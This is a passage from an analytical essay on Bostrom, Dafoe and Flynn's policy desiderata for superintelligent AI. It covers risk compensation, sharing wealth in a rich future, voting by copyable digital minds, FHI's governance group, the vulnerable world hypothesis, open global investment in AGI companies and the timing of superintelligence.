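The authors illustrate universal benefit with a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might kill everyone, whoever builds it puts her in danger. Fairness requires that people who bear the risks of someone else's project also get some of the rewards, so she should receive a share if things go well. Because nobody can compensate her after a fatal accident, she is due payment for the *risk*, whether or not the harm occurs. The authors generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle for public policy, but warn that charging innovators for the dangers they create, without crediting them for the benefits they spread, could discourage useful experiments.

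A critic might reply that they would not accept a stranger's payment as a substitute for being asked, and nothing in the argument rebuts this. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that prominent researchers consider it impermissible to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. On their view, promising people a share of the profits is not enough to make it permissible.

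The argument also won't persuade an actor who doesn't care about fairness. For such actors, the paper returns to the self-interested argument in *Superintelligence* for agreeing to share before anyone knows who will win, and extends it from wealth to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. Such an agreement works like insurance, so it becomes less attractive as the outcome becomes easier to predict, and a company that is confident of winning has much less reason to sign.

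### A small share of a very large economy

Mathematicians usually use epsilon for a tiny quantity. Epsilon-magnanimity is the willingness to give away a tiny share of one's resources, and the argument for it is that in a rich enough world, that share would be plenty for the people who receive it.

Take a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018. The total is about $304 trillion. For this to be 5 percent of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjustment for differences in prices between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow roughly 50 to 75 times, which is about six doublings. World output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings take 210 years. Hanson expects a doubling every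 year, or even every month, once human-level machine intelligence arrives in the form of emulated brains. Six doublings would then take six years or six months. (The LessWrong post gives the share as 0.00001 percent of output instead of 5 percent. That would need an economy 500,000 times larger still.)

The same reasoning applies to any value that a limited amount of money can largely satisfy, if people's main objection to it is the cost. Suppose a planner cares mostly about consumers who want cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor country, the planner permits factory farming. As the country gets richer, extra money matters less to consumers, and eventually even a slight concern for animals is enough for the planner to ban it. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all would never do so. The authors therefore argue that in a very rich world, whether the powerful are generous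 at all matters more than how generous they are, and that policy should try above all to keep altruism from ending up at zero.

They give several reasons for wanting this. Many people hold values that lose out only because money is short. Someone unsure which moral views are correct could give each plausible view its due at trivial cost. People who feel some duty to be charitable, or who would rather not be "a complete jerk", also have a reason to ensure it. The argument doesn't help with values that other people actively oppose or that no finite amount of resources can satisfy. It also assumes that the number of recipients stays limited.

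### Votes for minds that can copy themselves

In many rich countries people are free to have as many children as they can, and the state supports the children whose parents don't. This arrangement would collapse quickly if some parents could make a million digital children in an afternoon. Societies would have to restrict the creation of digital minds or risk the subsistence economy that *Superintelligence* describes. The authors prefer restrictions, and one possibility is to require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for it to live on.

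Elections raise a separate problem, even if every digital mind is well off. Suppose a country has ten million human voters and gives an equal vote to one digital person, who copies itself. After 24 doublings there are almost 17 million copies, which may all vote the same way. A democracy that expects this has three options, and each gives up something that democracies value:

- It can deny some persons an equal vote, even if they are just like humans in how they think and feel.
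- It can limit the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote.
- It can do neither, and let political power go to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies.

The paper considers variants of the first option. If voters had to split their vote with any copies or children, copying would not increase a family's total. But each child in a large human family would also get a smaller fraction of a vote. Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers, which would stop people from flooding an election with slow, cheap copies. It would also favour minds that can afford faster computers.

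The resulting desideratum is coordination and foresight in deciding which beings to create. A footnote adds that when the new minds are productive workers, as in Hanson's scenario, only *global* coordination could prevent a fall to subsistence. Preventing such a fall was one of Bostrom's main reasons for wanting a singleton in 2004. The need for worldwide control reappears here under the heading of population, though the word "singleton" does not.

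### How neutral is it?

Bostrom and his coauthors claim only to be "somewhat neutral" between common ideologies and interests. How far they succeed depends partly on the form of *f*. If special circumstances *add* to the weight someone gives an objective, even a person who gave it none should start to care about it. If they *multiply* that weight, a person who gave it none still has no reason to care. Several of the arguments about allocation are of the second kind, so they push many people in the same direction but leave some unmoved. The fairness argument moves only people who already accept some norm of fairness, and the planner with no concern for animals has no reason to change plans.

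Continuity is harder to defend as neutral. The authors concede in a footnote that if everyone's fortune went into an urn and each person drew one at random, the poor would gain on average and the elites would lose. They reply that people who favour redistribution on unselfish grounds want to reduce inequality, not to have a few of the poor change places with the rich. That is probably true of most of them. But the paper is meant to cover private interests as well as ideals, and a poor person thinking only of personal gain could reasonably favour the draw.

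Population policy has a similar problem. Someone who believes that more lives are always better, as long as they are worth living, might welcome a huge population near subsistence, and so could favor policy in the opposite direction.

### Fast decisions and dispersed power

Some of the desiderata are in tension. The authors would like a world that can act quickly and decisively, changing constitutions quickly and imposing global arrangements much faster than states negotiate treaties. They also want continuity, which includes avoiding unnecessary concentration of power, and their insurance argument favours spreading power widely. The word "unnecessary" makes these aims formally consistent, but only by leaving open how much concentration is necessary.

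Whether a wide distribution of power conflicts with decisive global action depends on what such a distribution means. For the authors, it means at least that individuals keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for instance through inalienable rights. A singleton could grant everyone such rights and still decide every global question alone. If a wide distribution means that citizens or states can refuse what the centre decides, it is much harder to combine with decisive global action.

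According to footnote 46, an epsilon-magnanimous future could come about because many actors with different values each have some influence, or because one extremely powerful actor happens to be generous. Both routes satisfy epsilon-magnanimity equally well, but the political philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost draws on, would not consider them equally good. He holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it.

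Rost considers the paper the closest predecessor to his own work on superintelligence in government, but objects that it neither specifies necessary conditions nor classifies failures. He sets six conditions, including legitimacy, accountability and freedom from domination, and rejects any proposal that fails even one. A superintelligence with limited governing authority fails four. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two are that citizens could not follow the ruler's reasons and could not control a ruler permanently more capable than they are. He thinks political theory has no answer to these yet. His test is strict, and he admits that existing courts and central banks don't pass it perfectly, but unlike a list of desirable properties, it can be used to rule out a proposal.

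Bostrom and colleagues allow, in a parenthesis, that the world could avoid this conflict by slowing AI down until ordinary institutions can keep up, instead of governing faster. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, replied that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was eager to collaborate, but wrote that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text before its later training, had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Slowing down would disrupt existing institutions less than rule by emergency decree would, but it would delay the benefits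 expected from expeditious progress, and people who hope AI will save their lives may not want to wait.

### What a list without weights can decide

The paper can settle a choice between two proposals only when one is at least as good as the other on all twelve desiderata and better on at least one, which will be rare. For example, a treaty organization in which every state has a veto is better for continuity, while an agency that can act within a day is better for speed. The paper gives no way to weigh continuity against speed, so it cannot settle which of the two to choose.

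Knowing the direction of the arrows doesn't help much in choosing between the treaty and the agency. All twelve desiderata are supposed to get extra weight in a world with superintelligence, so the balance among them may stay the same, and only objectives that are *not* on the list clearly lose relative weight. To choose, one would need to know how much each weight changes, and the paper gives no estimates of this.

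Later writers have approached the problem differently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) raises the question of whether value-neutral policy analysis is possible, and presents a tool meant to show the trade-offs in each policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which cites the vector field paper, argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. This is similar to the vector field approach, but it requires an actual policy for people to agree on.

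Bostrom and colleagues would concede much of this. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they describe it as a source of criteria for judging concrete proposals, leaving the proposals themselves to further research. They add that any proposal would have to fit the resources, political constraints and preferences of whoever carries it out. The LessWrong author was unsure what share of the important desiderata Bostrom and colleagues thought they had found, or why they thought it worth listing them so early. One use of the list is to catch omissions. For example, a treaty could do well on AI safety and conditional stabilization but not address who may create digital minds, how to treat them, or whether they can vote.

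## How did FHI governance researchers shape Bostrom's policy framing?

Bostrom wrote *What is a Singleton?* and *Superintelligence* alone, but he wrote the list of twelve desiderata with a political scientist and a project manager. The three don't say in the paper who contributed what, and their names are in alphabetical order, which doesn't indicate it either. The best available way to judge his co-authors' influence is to compare the joint paper with what Bostrom wrote alone before and after it.

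### A policy group inside FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, and put more effort into AI strategy, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. Bostrom finished a paper on openness in AI research that April. FHI hired Carrick Flynn as a research project manager. He and Allan Dafoe, then an assistant professor of political science at Yale, founded the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which soon had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. In December, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, the first version of the paper they published in 2020.

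FHI also announced, without giving a name, that it was recruiting a leading international relations specialist from a top American university. Dafoe fits the description. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a University of Oxford case study for Britain's national research assessment, lists him as a university employee from September 2018 and as the leader of the Centre for the Governance of AI, established within FHI that year. The 2018 version of the joint paper lists all three authors as affiliated with FHI's Governance of AI Program.

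The centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, and Dafoe moved to DeepMind. On his website, Bostrom gives his side of FHI's closure in 2024, blaming it on "increasing bureaucratic strangulation" by the local faculty administration. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded, so he wrote his most recent proposals outside both institutions.

### Bostrom on openness, April 2016

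In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom asks whether AI developers should publish their code and scientific ideas. He separates the control problem (making an AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good).

Bostrom thinks openness is mostly beneficial in the short term. Closer to superintelligence, it could bring competitors level, because they would then differ mainly in computing power and data. If making an AI safe took six months after it was otherwise finished, or made it run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slowdown, but one with rivals close behind would lose the lead to someone less careful.

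Bostrom calls it attractive that openness would also make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI. But openness would also make a singleton less likely to form, which he says "might be catastrophic". He treats these as separate effects, since a singleton can be democratic. His reasons for fearing a world without a singleton are mostly the same as in his earlier work, with more emphasis on cheap weapons that no defence can stop. He also doubts that a large number of AIs would keep each other in check, as Omohundro had hoped, because AIs built from shared code may all have the same flaw.

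An endnote contains a small model of who would win the race, in which building the AI takes *k* key ideas and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e<sup>−*ry*</sup>, and all *k* ideas with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For a group of *n* researchers, the probability for each idea is *q* = 1 − e<sup>−*nry*</sup>, so the group is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely to have found them all.

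If a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each idea, a group of ten has about a 65 percent chance. The group is therefore 6.5 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and almost 12,000 times as likely when five are. Secrecy forces every project to find all the ideas itself, which favours big companies and governments. Openness gives small groups a better chance of finding the last idea, but it also makes computing power more important, and the rich and powerful already have most of that. Bostrom doesn't know which effect would be larger. His interest in whether AI would preserve the existing distribution of power anticipates the desideratum of continuity.

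In the version of this paper published in 2017, Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments and says he is especially grateful to Flynn and Carl Shulman for help with several parts of the manuscript, so the paper does not purely reflect his thinking before the collaboration.

### What changed between the drafts

Ben Pace's *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* compares the 2016 and 2018 versions of the joint paper. The table combines his findings with the wording of the two abstracts.

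| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* | *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach* |
| Superintelligence | Could plausibly arrive "in the coming decades or century" | A "speculative prospect" |
| Vector field method | Lightly alluded to | In the title and explained in the text |
| Fourth heading | Mode | Process |
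| Desiderata under it | Responsibility and wisdom | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; adaptability |

Pace also noticed that the authors had substantially rewritten the opening, but he did not compare the rest section by section, so there may be other changes.

The vector field idea is less new than the 2018 title suggests. The 2016 abstract already presents the desiderata as considerations that deserve extra weight, which is the same idea without the mathematical metaphor. Pace wondered whether Bostrom and his coauthors had spelled the idea out because readers kept expecting them to take sides on values. If so, those readers deserve some of the credit for the clearer explanation. The 2018 version thanks 37 readers by name.

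The additions under "Process" look more like the work of the governance researchers, because they concern how institutions make decisions and when they should change their rules. So does the broad definition of governance, which includes norms that arise from companies, investors and campaign groups as well as the actions of states. Bostrom and colleagues cite research on transnational governance and on kinds of power in international politics, which is much closer to Dafoe's field than to Bostrom's. But one of the works on power is by Barnett and Duvall, and a Michael Barnett is among the people thanked for comments, so he may have suggested citing it.

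### How much came from the book?

Pace's own guess implies a smaller role for the co-authors. He suspected that Bostrom was starting a policy group headed by Dafoe, and that Bostrom asked himself what *Superintelligence* implied for policy and wrote down the answers as an obvious starting point.

Much of the list fits this explanation. The dangers of racing, the case for sharing the benefits, the population explosion of digital minds and the possible mistreatment of those minds are all in the book. The joint paper also contains little about how states and companies actually behave, which a political scientist might be expected to add. Dafoe took up that subject in his *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which has one part on the politics of AI and another on ideal governance. The desiderata belong almost entirely to ideal governance.

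But according to Pace, the new group was still the reason for writing the paper, and it may also have affected Bostrom's vocabulary. In April 2016 he wrote about the control problem and the *political* problem. In January 2017, a month after the joint draft, he gave a talk called *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. In the slides, he pairs control with "the AI governance problem" and recommends openness for now. He says that later the leading groups should coordinate or pool their research, be able to keep algorithms secret until sharing them is safe, and credibly commit to sharing both benefits and influence.

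The same slide lists "conditional stabilization" as a desired property. The talk came after the joint draft, so it can't show that Bostrom invented the phrase, but the idea is probably his. In the openness paper he had already described a leading project that uses its advantage to form a singleton and permanently prevent the launch of dangerous AI.

Bostrom's ideas also influenced the group. In 2020 Dafoe, Flynn and four others published *The Windfall Clause*, a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to share extreme profits. According to the University of Oxford's case study, the proposal extends an economic concept from *Superintelligence*, evidently the trillion-dollar promise that Bostrom used to illustrate the common good principle.

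On this evidence, Dafoe and Flynn probably did more to broaden the paper's scope, from what the world should look like to how institutions should decide, than to change Bostrom's view of the dangers.

### A world that a few people could destroy

The 2017 slides also define a "vulnerable world hypothesis". It holds that at some level of technology, any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world, whatever everyone else did afterwards. Bostrom developed this into *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a solo paper published in 2019. He was working on it while revising the joint paper, whose footnote on stabilization appears to cite a 2018 draft of the solo paper.

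The published version compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody knows how to put a ball back. One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He also broadens the definition to include technologies that tempt states to strike first and technologies that lead millions of people to each do a little damage.

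Civilization would be defenceless against such technologies as long as it stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, where states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Changing people's motives would not be enough, because if only one person in a million wanted to use an easily made bomb, that would still be about 8,000 people. Halting all dangerous research looks equally hard. This leaves preventive policing, which would have to be able to monitor and intercept almost anyone, and global governance, to restrain states. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck.

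Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or recommend building a global surveillance system today, and he acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny permanent. Surveillance would also have to work on the people who run it, who would have the best opportunity to misuse both the system and any technology it keeps from others. The hypothesis is also very hard to disprove. A thousand harmless inventions would not show that the next one is harmless, so someone who wanted more surveillance could always appeal to the hypothesis. Deciding how much freedom to give up requires at least a rough probability of a black ball, a technology that by default destroys civilization, and more harmless inventions give only weak evidence about that probability.

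In the joint paper, drastic stabilization is one of twelve desiderata and must be weighed against the others. In his own paper, Bostrom considers one danger and follows it to a severe remedy. Dafoe and Flynn may have had a moderating effect, but the difference could also reflect the papers' different purposes. On his website, Bostrom warns that many of his papers trace what follows from particular assumptions, and that people who read only some of them mistake this for his overall view.

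### Shares in the company that builds AGI

Bostrom (2025) returned to institutions in the working paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. He proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and that people and governments worldwide be free to buy their shares. In a preamble for LessWrong, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says his conviction in it is not very high. He wanted it considered alongside more radical plans.

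Bostrom's main example is a single American company, AGI Corp. Private investors, pension funds and foreign states buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. The United States makes the safety rules and can block a product or halt development. In return it promises not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell.

Such promises are easy to break, so the ownership is meant to protect them. Influential people in many countries, including the United States, would have a reason to oppose a seizure if it would lose them money. Rival states have less reason to race or commit sabotage if they own part of the winner. The company could also put data centres in several countries, or design them to keep running only while enough foreign governments send signed messages. No single government could then shut them down, but a large group could.

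Bostrom had an early version of this idea in the openness paper, where he suggested that AI developers hold stock in each other so that each would gain from a rival's success. In 2025 he proposed letting anyone who can afford a share buy one.

He argues that this would be fairer than a nationalized American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of humanity. He compares the two by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and approaches 1 if one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in the national project, its worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal but still extreme.

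This comparison works better for money than for power. Bostrom suggests, as an illustration, three classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1 percent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and everyone else's had one vote, the founders would control about 91 percent of the votes. He says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but the scheme would work financially even if they weren't.

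Of the twelve desiderata, the model does best on continuity, because it relies on existing property rights and gives people influence roughly in proportion to the wealth they already have. It does fairly well on speed, since company executives, whom Bostrom compares to commanders in the field, can act faster than treaty negotiators. It serves universal benefit only partly, because the girl in Azerbaijan would not automatically get a share. Somebody, such as a charity or her country's sovereign wealth fund, would have to buy one for her, or she would have to rely on taxes and foreign aid.

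How much the model helps AI safety depends on the number of companies. A single company with a long lead could pause to test its system, while several close competitors might not dare to. Bostrom does not favor either version. Selling shares also does not prevent rival projects, so stabilizing the world would take additional measures, such as licensing only one company and pressing other countries to ban competitors. He says almost nothing about digital minds beyond imagining a chief executive who must tell Wall Street that the company gave up billions because its models had a 40 percent chance of being conscious or otherwise mattering morally.

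Other writers would give control to governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project with a monopoly on AGI, modelled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat, with safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. Bostrom thinks private shareholders would better protect such a project against seizure and a company would be quicker to set up. But he concedes that other countries might see an intergovernmental body as more legitimate, and that they would probably pay less American tax on their returns under that arrangement.

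In the 2025 paper, Bostrom cites Dafoe's research agenda but not the joint paper, and thanks neither Dafoe nor Flynn. His way of comparing proposals is nevertheless similar to the joint paper's. He says that AI poses challenges beyond those of most other policy areas, that every design will fall short on some "reasonable desiderata", and that the choice is between imperfect options. He also considers whether the people who now hold power would agree to the plan, a test that the joint paper mentions only briefly.

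### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

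Developers could also delay AGI, which would give researchers time to reduce *x* while people go on dying of other causes. In many of Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could study the real system. Bostrom wanted to protect this pause in 2016, when he warned that close competition would make it impossible.

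Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the paper as "we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Bostrom is more careful, writing that the models don't imply particular policies, partly because nobody fully controls the timing. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as developers moving to less cooperative countries, or governments building a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause and pushing the world toward totalitarianism. In an opening note to the LessWrong version, he says he left out the perspective that counts future generations, from which extinction would be a much greater loss.

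Bostrom had already focused on people now alive in the openness paper, where he pointed out that almost 1 percent of the population dies each year, so even a small delay matters to anyone who gives existing people priority. The joint paper also gives the chance to save their lives as a reason for faster progress, but leaves readers to decide how much weight it deserves.
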